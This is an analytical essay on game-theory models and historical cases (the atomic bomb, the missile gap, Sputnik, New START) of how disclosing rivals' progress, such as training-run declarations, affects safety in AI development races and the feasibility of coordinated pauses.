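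Each state tries to maximise its expected payoff:

(own chance of winning × own safety) + (rival's chance of winning × rival's safety × (1 − enmity))

Cutting safety makes a state more likely to win but reduces the value of winning. The more decisive the race, the more a state gains from each cut. With no information or private information, risk therefore rises with decisiveness whenever there is any risk. With public information, Emery-Xu and colleagues prove only that a fully decisive race is riskier than one decided almost entirely by luck.

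They expect decisiveness to be low early in a research programme and high when a technology is a new version of an existing one. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, so nobody could say how much extra effort would help. By 1942 the United States could forecast the remaining work accurately, and it then greatly increased its spending.

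### Close rivals and distant rivals

Under private information, weak states are the dangerous ones. A state with low capability expects to be behind and cuts safety to catch up, while a strong state expects to win and takes more care. Under public information, the gap between the states matters more than the strength of either. In the limit of full decisiveness, the rule is

leader's safety = min(1, gap ÷ enmity)

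The leader's safety equals the gap in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. This is the highest safety the leader can choose without making it worthwhile for the state behind to overtake. To overtake, that state would have to cut its own safety to the leader's safety minus the gap, and winning would then be worth only that much. Losing is worth the leader's safety multiplied by 1 minus enmity. Overtaking therefore stops being worthwhile once the gap is at least enmity times the leader's safety.

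The table shows the resulting risk of disaster when enmity is 0.9. The last column comes from solving the same payoffs for a decisiveness of 5.

| Gap in capability | Risk, full decisiveness | Risk, decisiveness of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 56% |
| 0.09 | 90% | 55% |
| 0.45 | 50% | 44% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 15% |

When luck plays a larger part, close rivals gain less from cutting corners and keep more of their safety. But a distant rival still causes some risk. At a gap of 0.9 and a decisiveness of 5, the weaker state wins about a fifth of the time, and its safety is only 0.35.

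Public information can raise or lower the risk, as two pairs of states show. Suppose enmity is 0.9 and the race is fully decisive. Under private information, a state's safety is its capability divided by 1.9, up to a maximum of 1. If two strong states have capabilities of 1.40 and 1.31, the stronger wins with a safety of 0.74, and the risk is 26%. If both then learn that the gap is only 0.09, the risk rises to 90%. If the capabilities are instead 0.95 and 0.05, the risk under private information is 50%. Once both states learn that the gap is 0.9, the weaker one stops trying to overtake and the risk falls to zero.

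### When public information becomes riskier

Whether openness is safer overall depends on how often rivals turn out to be close and how strongly they react. Emery-Xu and colleagues average over all possible pairs of states. In the case they plot, with enmity at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, private information is riskier when decisiveness is below about 6, and public information is riskier when it is higher.

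The ranking of the two conditions reverses because states that know they are close react strongly to changes in decisiveness. When two states know they are equally capable, the payoffs imply that each chooses a safety of 2 ÷ (decisiveness × enmity), up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.9, safety is 0.22 at a decisiveness of 10, 0.44 at 5, and reaches the maximum once decisiveness falls to about 2.2. Under private information, a weak state still fears that its rival is far ahead, so it raises its safety more slowly as decisiveness falls.

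The decisiveness threshold of 6 applies only to the plotted values of enmity and µ. At that level, a state with a lead of 0.5, half of what it could gain by abandoning safety altogether, wins 95% of the time. Nobody has measured the decisiveness of AI development, and Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that it is hard to quantify.

With the plotted values, the difference between private and public information also disappears at full decisiveness, where the 2013 formulas give a risk of 49% under both. Emery-Xu and colleagues print a general condition for public information to be riskier in this limit, µ > [(enmity + 1)³ + enmity²] ÷ (3 × enmity). The cube should be a square according to the 2013 formulas, and even the corrected condition holds only when enmity is below about 0.6. When enmity is 0.9, the true threshold for µ is about 1.44, not the 2.84 given by the printed condition.

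Emery-Xu and colleagues recommend openness while progress is uncertain and secrecy once a race is in its final stages. Declaration rules would be hard to run this way. A law that requires developers to publish how much compute they use might reduce risk for several years and then increase it, and officials would have to recognise the change in time to stop publication.

AI could plausibly fall on either side of the threshold. Developers can use scaling laws to predict roughly how much a model will improve with more compute, which suggests high decisiveness. But a lead in resources does not reliably produce a better model, as GPT-5 and Grok 4 showed.

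The loser of an AI race could also cause a disaster, for example by releasing a badly tested system a month after the winner. In an extension of the model, overall safety is a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's safety. Each state then bears less of the harm from its own carelessness. Under no information, with equal weights and an enmity of 0.9, each state chooses 45% less safety than when only the winner's safety counts, unless it was already choosing the maximum. In simulations with public information, risk also rises as the loser's safety counts for more.

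### A warning that reveals progress

These models take what each side knows as given. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, a November 2026 paper by Ding, an economist at Renmin University of China, a laboratory finds verifiable evidence that its AI model has a dangerous capability and decides whether to reveal that evidence. A public warning would let others defend themselves, as when Anthropic warned in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview could find serious software vulnerabilities. But advanced projects produce such findings more often, so a warning also suggests to a rival that the laboratory has made progress. The rival can then keep to its planned pace or speed up.

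An invented case shows how this works.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| q | Share of laboratories with a dangerous finding that are advanced | 0.6 |
| u | Probability of an advanced sender above which the rival prefers to speed up | 0.4 |
| K_H | Loss to an advanced laboratory if the rival speeds up | 2 |
| K_L | Loss to a less advanced laboratory if the rival speeds up | 1 |
| b | Benefit to the laboratory of giving a warning | 1.4 |
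| C | Highest possible cost of preparing a warning (costs range evenly from 0 to C) | 4 |

When q is greater than u, Ding calculates a threshold for the benefit:

K_H + (1 − q) × u × (K_H − K_L) ÷ (q − u) = 2 + (0.4 × 0.4 × 1) ÷ 0.2 = 2.8

If the benefit is below the threshold, the rival speeds up with a probability equal to the benefit divided by the threshold. Here that is 1.4 ÷ 2.8, so the rival speeds up after half of all warnings.

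The rival can't do better by always speeding up or by always ignoring warnings. If it always sped up, an advanced laboratory would lose 2 by giving a warning worth 1.4, so only less advanced laboratories would give warnings, and the rival would have no reason to speed up. If it always ignored warnings, both kinds of laboratory would give them equally often, 60% of warnings would come from advanced laboratories, and the rival would want to speed up.

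When the rival speeds up half the time, an advanced laboratory expects to lose 1 by giving a warning, so it warns only if preparing the warning costs less than 0.4, as it does for 10% of advanced laboratories. A less advanced laboratory expects to lose 0.5, so it warns if the cost is below 0.9, as it is for 22.5% of less advanced laboratories. As a result, 40% of warnings come from advanced laboratories, exactly the share that leaves the rival indifferent between its two options.

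Compulsory publication would make the rival speed up more often per report. Advanced laboratories could no longer stay silent, so they would send 60% of the reports and the rival would speed up after every report. Out of 100 dangerous findings, voluntary disclosure produces 15 warnings and makes the rival speed up seven or eight times, while compulsory publication produces 100 warnings and makes it speed up 100 times. Compulsory publication could still be safer if defenders' countermeasures work well enough, because it tells them about 85 dangers they would otherwise have missed.

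Paying laboratories to issue warnings also intensifies the race. If a subsidy raises the benefit of issuing one from 1.4 to 1.8, the number of warnings rises from 15 to 19 in every 100 findings, but the rival now speeds up after 64% of them. The share of warnings from advanced laboratories stays at 40%, so officials who looked only at the published warnings would see no sign that the subsidy had intensified the race.

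The outcome is better when a laboratory can also report privately to defenders, for a slightly smaller benefit of 1.2. As long as laboratories still issue some public warnings, the rival now speeds up after only 10% of them, because if it did so more often, advanced laboratories would all switch to the private channel. Laboratories report 31 of every 100 findings, publicly or privately, about twice as many as before. Ding assumes that the private reports never leak.

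Ding also proves that voluntary warnings reduce the risk of an accident if the laboratory's only reason to speak is to prevent a shared accident. Because the laboratory would suffer from both the accident and the rival's pursuit, it speaks only when it expects the warning to do more good than harm. This guarantee fails if someone offers the laboratory a large enough reward for speaking. In Ding's numerical example, warnings increase the risk if the rival speeds up after more than three-quarters of them.

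### From warnings to training-run declarations

Ding's model is about warnings of danger, so applying it to training-run declarations extends it. In some respects, a declaration would probably provoke more pursuit than a warning would. Proof of a hazard makes the rival more cautious by showing that rushing could cause an accident. A declaration of 5×10²⁶ FLOP shows that a developer is making a large effort but doesn't prove that anything is dangerous. It also gives defenders no particular flaw to repair.

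However, the model does not let a rival slow down when it gets no bad news; the rival just keeps to its planned pace. Compulsory declarations would also reveal when a competitor had no large run coming, and a company that had been hurrying because it wrongly expected one might then slow down. Ding also assumes that the rival still has a chance of catching up. If the lead were too large, news of it would discourage the rival, much as a large gap does in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues.

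The argument about selection applies more easily here. A company whose lead is at stake can keep quiet unless the law requires it to publish, so rivals would take a compulsory declaration more seriously than a voluntary announcement. A duty to report confidentially, as in the American proposal and most of the EU's rules, is closer to Ding's private channel and avoids the problem as long as the regulator keeps the reports secret.

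### An experiment on falling behind

The models assume that competitors calculate their best response. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Each played a company racing against one other company.

In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid slightly more per round, but the main reward was a prize of 100 units, worth £2, for whoever had gone further by the end. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

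The winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. In a nine-round race in the 90% group, two players who always chose Safe would tie and earn 59 units each, while two who always chose Unsafe would tie and could expect only about 7 units each.

Players nevertheless chose Unsafe often. From the second round on, they did so 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but the data did not support this. A separate test of each person's appetite for risk also did not predict how they played.

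The rival's behaviour was a better guide to a player's choice. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. That result was only just statistically significant, and was no longer significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates show the opposite, with those further ahead slightly more likely to choose it again.

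Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their original predictions failed, and they warn against reading the patterns as cause and effect. Every player could see the rival's position throughout, so the experiment can't show whether revealing it makes people more reckless. Hiding the rival's position from half the pairs would test that directly.

Players reacted to whether their rival was being careful. If this effect is real, it matters for what declarations should contain, because a declaration of compute, dates and data doesn't show how much safety testing a developer is doing. Its competitors would have to guess, and might assume the worst.

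### More than two competitors

Emery-Xu and colleagues study only two states, but the 2013 formulas can be applied to more than two teams. With an enmity of 1 and µ at 2, five teams face a risk of 60% under no information and about 67% under either private or public information. Moving from private to public information adds less than one percentage point, compared with eight points for two teams. So in a race between the five leading developers, the number of competitors may matter more than how much they know about one another. The two-player results are a better guide if the relevant race is between the American and Chinese governments.

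All the models also assume that the race ends when one developer wins. In 2025, leading developers overtook one another within weeks, and none won permanently. A company that expects another chance next month has less reason to take risks with this month's release. The models fit better if one system would give its owner a lasting advantage, as some governments and developers fear.

Competitors could also change the stakes by pledging to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge of this kind by every firm to the 2013 model. If firms pledge half and value the donations as highly as their own profits, the effective enmity halves. An enmity of 0.9 becomes 0.45, and a gap of 0.45 then produces no risk instead of 50%. Bova and colleagues also find that firms often accept a wider range of pledges once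 they know one another's capabilities. Disclosure might therefore be less dangerous if competitors had time to agree on a pledge before reacting to what they learned.

### Competitors that can catch up

In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues, a competitor that discovers it is behind can respond only by changing its level of safety. A real government could also buy more chips, subsidise its developers or steal the leader's methods. It might therefore respond to a declaration by expanding its programme while keeping the same safety standard. This would speed up the race, but it would not appear as a change in either model.

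The finding that distant rivals relax may also depend on how hostile they are. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) analyses when states use a technology before learning how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the one behind is not very capable, the one behind holds back from unsafe use unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in an earlier version of this work, a larger gap increased the risk when enmity was high. A declaration showing a bitter enemy that it is far behind might then be more dangerous than one showing that the two are level.

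A leader could also offer the trailing state a reason not to race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a model in which the leader shares some of its technical discoveries and the other state gives up one kind of technology in return. When the rewards of supremacy are high, the success of this exchange depends on the size of the gap, so both sides would need a reasonable idea of it before they could negotiate. Competitors might also want declarations so that they can agree to stop racing and then monitor each other for cheating, a possibility that none of the race models above includes.

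### Compute as a measure of position

The race models assume that public information reveals true capability. A declaration reveals compute, which is only one part of capability. Judged by compute alone, some of Anthropic's frontier models of 2026 would have looked weaker than Grok 4.

Such mistakes can do harm in either direction. Suppose the race is fully decisive, enmity is 0.9 and the true gap is 0.45. If both sides knew the gap, the risk would be 50%. If they instead believe, based on the declared figures, that the gap is only 0.09, the leader cuts its safety to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90%, although its actual lead would have allowed much more care.

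Suppose the true gap is 0.09, but the state behind has unusually efficient methods, and its low compute figure makes the gap look like 0.45. The leader thinks it has room to be cautious and chooses a safety of 0.5. The other state knows the true gap and can overtake with a safety of just under 0.41. The risk is then about 59%, well below the 90% that would follow if both knew the truth, but the leader loses a race it expected to win. An efficient developer might therefore be happy to declare its compute but reluctant to explain why it needs so little. After one such surprise, its rivals would probably stop treating a low figure as reassuring.

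## Does seeing that a rival has held back help both sides slow down?

A developer can know how advanced its rival is without knowing whether the rival is still advancing. The models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues deal with how advanced a rival is. Knowing whether it is still advancing also matters, because a developer that would like to slow down may be willing to do so only if it can see others doing the same.

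In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but thought an enforceable deal would be very hard to reach. By September, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), AI executives increasingly believed they couldn't safely slow the race on their own.

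### A race in which firms can stop

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with the exchange between Hassabis and Amodei, then models the problem. Two firms develop the same technology at the same speed. Either can stop at any time but can't restart. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. A disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. The rate at which disasters strike, called the hazard, depends on how far the more advanced firm has got, and falls to zero once both have stopped.

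Suppose progress raises a firm's own profits at a rate of 50% a year and reduces its rival's at a rate of 25%. The hazard starts at 10% a year and grows at 40% a year. A firm whose rival has stopped will keep going until the hazard reaches 50%, because before then it gains more from progress than it loses from the hazard. The hazard takes ln(0.5 ÷ 0.1) ÷ 0.4, or about four years, to reach that level.

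If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond this threshold. Fudenberg and Koh prove this by backward induction, which starts from the last decision and works back:

1. Suppose one firm has stopped at the threshold. The other has nothing more to gain from going on alone, so it stops too.
2. Now suppose both are still going when they reach the threshold. Each knows that if it stops, the other will see this and stop as well, which ends the danger.
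3. A firm that kept going could at best hope that its rival would stand still. Even then, the hazard would outweigh the extra profit. Both firms therefore stop.

The same argument works for more than two firms, because each stop leads to the next.

The threshold limits the race, but in the example there is still a 63% chance of disaster within the first four years. If the firms could bind themselves to a common stopping date, they would stop after about 2.3 years, when the chance of disaster so far is 31%. At that point the hazard reaches 25%, which equals the gain in their profits when both advance together. But if one firm stopped then on its own, its rival would carry on to the four-year mark, even with perfect visibility, because the rival would still gain by advancing alone.

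The model also assumes that the danger ends when development does. If existing models remained dangerous, a firm would face the current hazard whether or not it stopped, so even a severe hazard would give it a reason to stop only if the hazard were still growing.

### When news of a stop arrives late

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random detection lag, which averages 1/ω, so a larger ω means faster detection. The firm learns that its rival has stopped but not when. Before detection, it can't tell whether the rival is still racing or has already stopped.

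This lag depends on how often developers report. If a developer stops at a random moment, a monthly report will reveal it after about two weeks on average, and an annual report after about six months. The American trade associations wanted one or two reports a year.

Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a constant hazard, from which the cost of the difference can be calculated. If their unit of time is a year, the hazard is 1 per year, which gives a 63% chance of disaster in a year of racing. Future profits are discounted at 10% a year, and progress affects profits as before. Each firm would rather stop immediately, provided the other does too. Stopping together is worth ten years of current profit to each firm, while racing forever is worth only 1.2 years.

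| | Average lag of two weeks | Average lag of six months |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster before the rival learns of the stop | 4% | 33% |
| Value of stopping first, in years of current profit | 9.5 | 6.3 |

During the lag, the firm that stopped first loses ground to its rival and remains exposed to the danger. But even with a six-month lag, it does much better than it would by racing forever. For endless racing to sustain itself in this example, the average lag must exceed

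(λ − α + β) ÷ (r × α) = (1 − 0.5 + 0.25) ÷ (0.1 × 0.5) = 15 years

Here λ is the hazard, α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and r is the discount rate. With a discount rate of 50%, the limit falls to three years. Above the limit, endless racing is one possible equilibrium, but the firms might still stop. A few months' delay in disclosure therefore makes stopping more dangerous, but with these numbers it wouldn't keep two firms from stopping if each expected the other to respond sensibly.

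Even with faster detection, each firm would still prefer to stop second. The firm that stops second earns extra profit during the lag, but both firms lose value for as long as neither stops. A shorter lag reduces the reward for holding out but not the loss, so firms hold out for less time. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when detection is fast enough, firms overshoot the threshold on average by at most the order of 1/ω.

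This guarantee is weak unless detection is very fast. In the constant-hazard example, it applies only if the average lag is below about 20 days. The upper limit on the average overshoot is 1.8 years of racing with a two-week lag and about 15 days with a one-day lag. The actual overshoot could be much smaller.

### When a rival might never stop

In the model so far, each firm knows that the other will stop when stopping is in its interest. A real developer may suspect that its rival will never stop because the rival's leaders think the danger is imaginary. The next version of the model defines trust as the probability that the rival is not of this kind.

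One firm can stop first and hope that its rival follows when it hears the news, or both can stop on an agreed date. Going first requires more trust when detection is slow. An agreed date instead tempts each firm to keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped.

Fudenberg and Koh find that the outcome depends on the level of trust between firms. When trust is low, firms always race until disaster strikes, because if one stopped, the other probably wouldn't follow. When trust is moderate, they may both stop on an agreed date or race forever, but neither will stop first. When trust is high, a firm gains by stopping first if its rival seems unlikely to do so, which limits the chance that two firms willing to stop will race forever.

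Faster detection makes it safer for a firm to stop first, but it also undermines an agreement to stop on a set date, because each firm loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped. The table shows the result in the constant-hazard example if each firm thinks there is an 8.3% chance that its rival is willing to stop.

| Average detection lag | What happens if both firms are in fact willing to stop |
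|---|---|
| Three years | They may stop together immediately or race forever |
| One year | They always race forever |
| Six months | The chance that they race forever is at most 90% |
| Two weeks | The chance that they race forever is at most 33% |

Reducing the lag from three years to one therefore does harm, because it makes an agreed date unworkable without making it safe to go first. Going first becomes worthwhile only when the lag falls below about seven months.

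This reversal happens only within a narrow range of trust. In the example, faster detection can be harmful if trust is between about 7% and 12%. If the hazard is 0.6 instead of 1, the range is 34% to 42%. Outside the harmful range, faster detection helps or makes no difference. Nobody has measured how much AI developers trust one another in this sense, so a regulator couldn't tell whether the developers were in that range.

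When the technology is less dangerous, a firm also needs to trust its rival more before it will stop first, because racing is less disastrous and the firm has less reason to risk stopping alone. When the hazard falls from 1 to 0.6, the minimum trust needed rises from 8% to 19% with a six-month lag, and from 5% to 14% with a two-week lag.

### Whether a rival would follow

Other models differ on how strongly a rival would respond. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, if one firm can convincingly commit to going more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may be better off.

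*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds a weaker response. In its model, three competing laboratories pass through a dangerous stage of AI development in 18 months, while a common rule would extend that to 69 months. If only one laboratory follows the rule, the others slow down, but less than the rule would require. The paper also considers the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed. It doesn't slow the race in the model because each laboratory still gains as much from going faster.

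*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic still. In its model, a catastrophe would hurt every firm no matter which one caused it, so the cost cancels out when a firm compares deploying first with letting its rival do so. The prospect of a worse catastrophe therefore doesn't deter firms from racing. Fudenberg and Koh reach the opposite result because in their model a firm can end the danger by stopping, provided its rival sees this and follows.

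### Pauses that can end

The threshold in *Racing to Ruin* comes from backward induction, which depends on a stop being permanent. Real developers can resume training after a pause, so the threshold no longer holds. The threat of a renewed race can then support an early stop, but similar threats can also keep a race going beyond the paper's threshold.

In a second model, from *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each firm can choose any speed from zero to a maximum and change it at any time. Knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a steady rate below that maximum. A disaster can happen only while the leading firm's capability exceeds what this knowledge can make safe. The firms can race at full speed, or pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety knowledge does.

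In an example with invented values, progress at full speed raises a firm's own profits at 40% a year and lowers its rival's at 20% a year. Safety advances at half the maximum speed, the discount rate is 30%, and the hazard is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety. If the hazard is below 10% a year, a firm always gains by breaking away, so the two can't keep pacing. Between 10% and 20%, both racing and pacing can be equilibria. Above 20%, pacing can last but permanent racing can't, provided each firm's choice depends only on the current position.

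These results assume that each firm sees the other's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where a firm's new models stay hidden for a fixed lag, until it deploys them. A firm that secretly goes at full speed can then build a lead before its rival notices. With a six-month lag and safety advancing at half speed, the hidden lead equals three months of full-speed work. Once the rival notices, it can start racing too, but it can't remove the lead.

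With the invented values, the longest lag at which pacing can still last depends heavily on the hazard.

| Hazard while capability is ahead of safety | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 10.5% a year | 3 months |
| 11% a year | 6 months |
| 12% a year | 13 months |
| 15% a year | 3 years |

If a rival heard about the invented run only when the model went on sale, about six months would have passed since the run began. A declaration at the start would remove nearly all of that lag. Fudenberg and Koh suggest another remedy, letting outside evaluators such as METR follow a laboratory's internal research.

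The lag may do more harm in practice than in this model, where a hidden AI system earns nothing and poses no danger until its release. AI companies already use their unreleased systems to speed up research, so a company with a hidden lead could use it to get further ahead.

### How long a pause remains safe

A pause also becomes easier to break as it goes on. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one six months behind the other, in which both stop improving their AI but keep adding chips. The country behind would need 12 months to catch up if it secretly resumed at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it resumed after a year, and 5.7 months if it resumed after two, even though the gap between the two countries' models would not have changed during the pause.

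The other country must detect the breach and restart its programme within that time. Detecting it after ten months would be soon enough for a breach at the start of the pause, but too late for one a year later. If the two countries had equal compute, the one behind would need only 4.4 months even at the start. These figures come from a scenario in which compute doubles every six months, so the exact dates are uncertain, but the window will shrink whenever chips accumulate during a pause.

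Gan also finds that monitoring can deter cheating without being very reliable. In the main example, a 32% chance of catching a breach in time is enough to make cheating not worthwhile at the start of the pause. But a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time, and a rival that feared a mistake or a reckless leader might find that too risky.

### What declarations show about a pause

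Training-run declarations fit these models imperfectly because they announce when a run starts, whereas the firms in *Racing to Ruin* need to know when a rival has stopped. Suppose a developer starts two large runs a year on average, at irregular intervals, and declares each one immediately. Even if it never paused, there would be a 61% chance of no declaration in any given three-month period. That chance falls to 5% only when the period is extended to 18 months. Even prompt declarations can therefore leave a very long detection lag. A developer with a regular schedule would reveal a pause sooner, when it missed an expected start.

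When developers don't declare every training run, the absence of a declaration is even weaker evidence of a pause. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer has paused. Seeing no declaration raises that estimate to 91% if an active developer would have declared a run with 90% probability, but only to 67% if the probability was 50%.

If developers had to declare only training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, Anthropic could have appeared to pause in 2026 while advancing the frontier with smaller runs. Developers can also improve their methods through small experiments. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) treats limits on such research as a separate verification problem and points out that researchers need compute to test their ideas. Tracking how a developer uses its remaining chips could therefore provide some evidence of whether this research is continuing.

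Whether declarations help both sides slow down also depends on who sees them. If they are confidential, as in the American proposal and the EU's rules, a regulator might know that two developers had both paused while each still believed the other was racing.

### Designing declarations to show a pause

A regulator could solve part of the problem by requiring developers to report when a run ends and to confirm regularly that they have no run under way or planned. The American proposal included quarterly confirmations, but monthly ones would come closer to the two-week lag in the example. The confirmations would have to cover every large run, including those for models that a developer never intends to sell, and inspectors would have to check them because a developer could falsely confirm a pause.

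The regulator could tell rivals only whether each developer had a run above the threshold, and keep the compute, data and model size confidential. Rivals would learn whether the others were active, but little about who was ahead or by how much. Revealing their relative positions can make a race more dangerous when two competitors are close. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that governments share more, including data-centre locations and updates on internal capabilities, so that they can judge when to restrain development together. The capability updates would also reveal developers' relative positions.

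Even yes-or-no reports about new training runs would help competitors predict a launch. They would harm developers much less during a pause, when there are no new runs to reveal. Developers might therefore accept frequent reports starting the day a joint pause took effect, even if they would refuse them at other times.

An authority could also hold each developer's promise to pause and bring them all into force on the same day, so that no developer had to go first. It would need penalties for any developer that kept training while waiting for proof that the others had stopped. Developers would also have to keep declaring their chips during the pause and give notice before restarting. As the number of chips grew, the authority would have to check more often, because a developer that broke the pause would need less time to catch up.

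## What happened when rivals learned of each other's programmes?

The race models depend on quantities nobody has measured, such as decisiveness and trust. Past races provide more direct evidence of how governments and companies react to news of a rival. The main difficulty is working out what they would have done without the news.

### The German bomb and the missile gap

The American atomic bomb programme grew partly out of ignorance of Germany's prospects. Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons in 1939 because he feared that Germany would build one. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote his later remark that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known that Germany would fail. In late 1944 American investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the Manhattan Project continued and only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat,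 left. By then the United States had other reasons to want the weapon, including the war with Japan.

Ignorance also contributed to the missile race of the 1950s. In October 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. The United States tested its first in 1958 and had 40 by 1961, when it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4.

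Emery-Xu and colleagues blame the build-up on the false estimate, but the dates only partly support this. The United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, and it deployed about 96% of them after learning in 1961 that the estimate was wrong. The earlier fear had started programmes that were hard to stop, and the air force and its supporters in Congress wanted large numbers anyway. Better information might have prevented the build-up if it had come in 1957.

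In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the US deputy defence secretary, said in a speech that American nuclear forces were far stronger than Soviet ones, so the Soviet government knew that its bluff had failed. The following year it secretly sent medium-range missiles to Cuba, from where they could reach much of the United States. Historians disagree about whether it mainly wanted to make up for its shortage of long-range missiles or to protect Cuba from invasion.

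### Sputnik

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The launch should not have been a complete surprise, because the US and Soviet governments had both announced plans to launch satellites in 1955. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the United States underestimated Soviet progress, and President Eisenhower did not treat speed as a priority.

After Sputnik, Eisenhower gave the American satellite project, Vanguard, higher priority. Its first attempt failed in December 1957. The United States put a satellite into orbit at the end of January 1958, less than four months after Sputnik, and created NASA later that year.

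News of Sputnik clearly caused much of the American response. However, the United States launched its own satellite so quickly because the army already had a suitable rocket, which it had test-flown in 1956. Sputnik mainly made the government use its existing technology with more urgency.

The 1955 announcement is closer to a training-run declaration than the launch is, because in it the Soviet Union told a rival what it planned to do. The United States reacted very little until it saw the plan carried out.

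### Sorting the cases by gap and secrecy

Emery-Xu and colleagues use these races and two other nuclear cases to illustrate their model. They sort the cases by how far the weaker state lags behind a capable leader and by whether the states know each other's capabilities.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities secret** | South Africa's nuclear weapons: low risk | Missile race: high risk |
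| **Capabilities public** | Space race: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

South Africa secretly assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and built five more by 1990. Its rivals did not know how far behind they were, and none started a programme in response. Most countries have promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that countries with the technical ability, such as Argentina and Brazil, see that they are too far behind for a race to be worthwhile.

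The pattern matches the model, but other explanations fit at least as well. South Africa's neighbours could not have built nuclear weapons even if they had known about its programme. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept inspections, receive help with civilian nuclear power and risk sanctions if they cheat. Some also rely on a nuclear-armed ally.

The missile race is also hard to classify. The table lists it under a large gap because the United States believed it was far behind, though it was ahead. Sputnik, which is in a different cell, went up on the same type of rocket as the first Soviet intercontinental missile. The launch made Khrushchev's boasts about missiles more believable, so the two cases are parts of one contest.

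Events after 1961 fit the table badly. Both governments knew that the Soviet Union was far behind, which should have discouraged it from racing. Instead, it kept building, and by about 1970 it had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for exceptions when enmity is high, and give North Korea as an example. But if enmity can override the effect of a large gap, the table offers little guidance on the hostile rivals that governments worry about most.

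The sorting also uses "risk" loosely. In the model, risk comes from neglecting safety, but the evidence for the missile race is the number of missiles, and a hurried satellite launch endangered very few people. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose the one case in each cell to illustrate the model, so the table can't test it.

### Confidential data under New START

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, is the best example of routine disclosure between rivals. From February 2011 it limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Twice a year, each sent the other a detailed account of its missiles, launchers, bombers and warheads, broken down by base.

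Between these reports, the two governments notified each other of changes, such as a missile leaving the factory or moving to another base. By early 2023 they had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications, or nearly six a day. Each missile had its own identification number, so the other side could follow it from place to place. The treaty also provided for up to 18 inspections a year in each country and the exchange of flight data from up to five missile tests a year, though the public saw mainly the totals.

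The exchanges revealed things that satellites could not, such as the number of warheads on a missile inside its silo. Inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, which the host covered to hide their design.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds no known major failure in the verification systems of New START and two earlier treaties that also combined self-reporting with inspections. There were few known attempts at serious violations, and the systems detected all of them. This is good evidence that declarations can be accurate when inspectors check them, though Baker can count only violations that became known.

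It is harder to show that the exchanges steadied relations. The exchanges continued after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and both countries met the treaty's limits by the 2018 deadline. Neither started a build-up because of a false estimate like the one in the 1950s. But the treaty also capped the weapons, and both countries had been cutting their arsenals for two decades. Without a similar pair of rivals that had limits but no exchanges, nobody can separate the effect of the exchanges from that of the limits.

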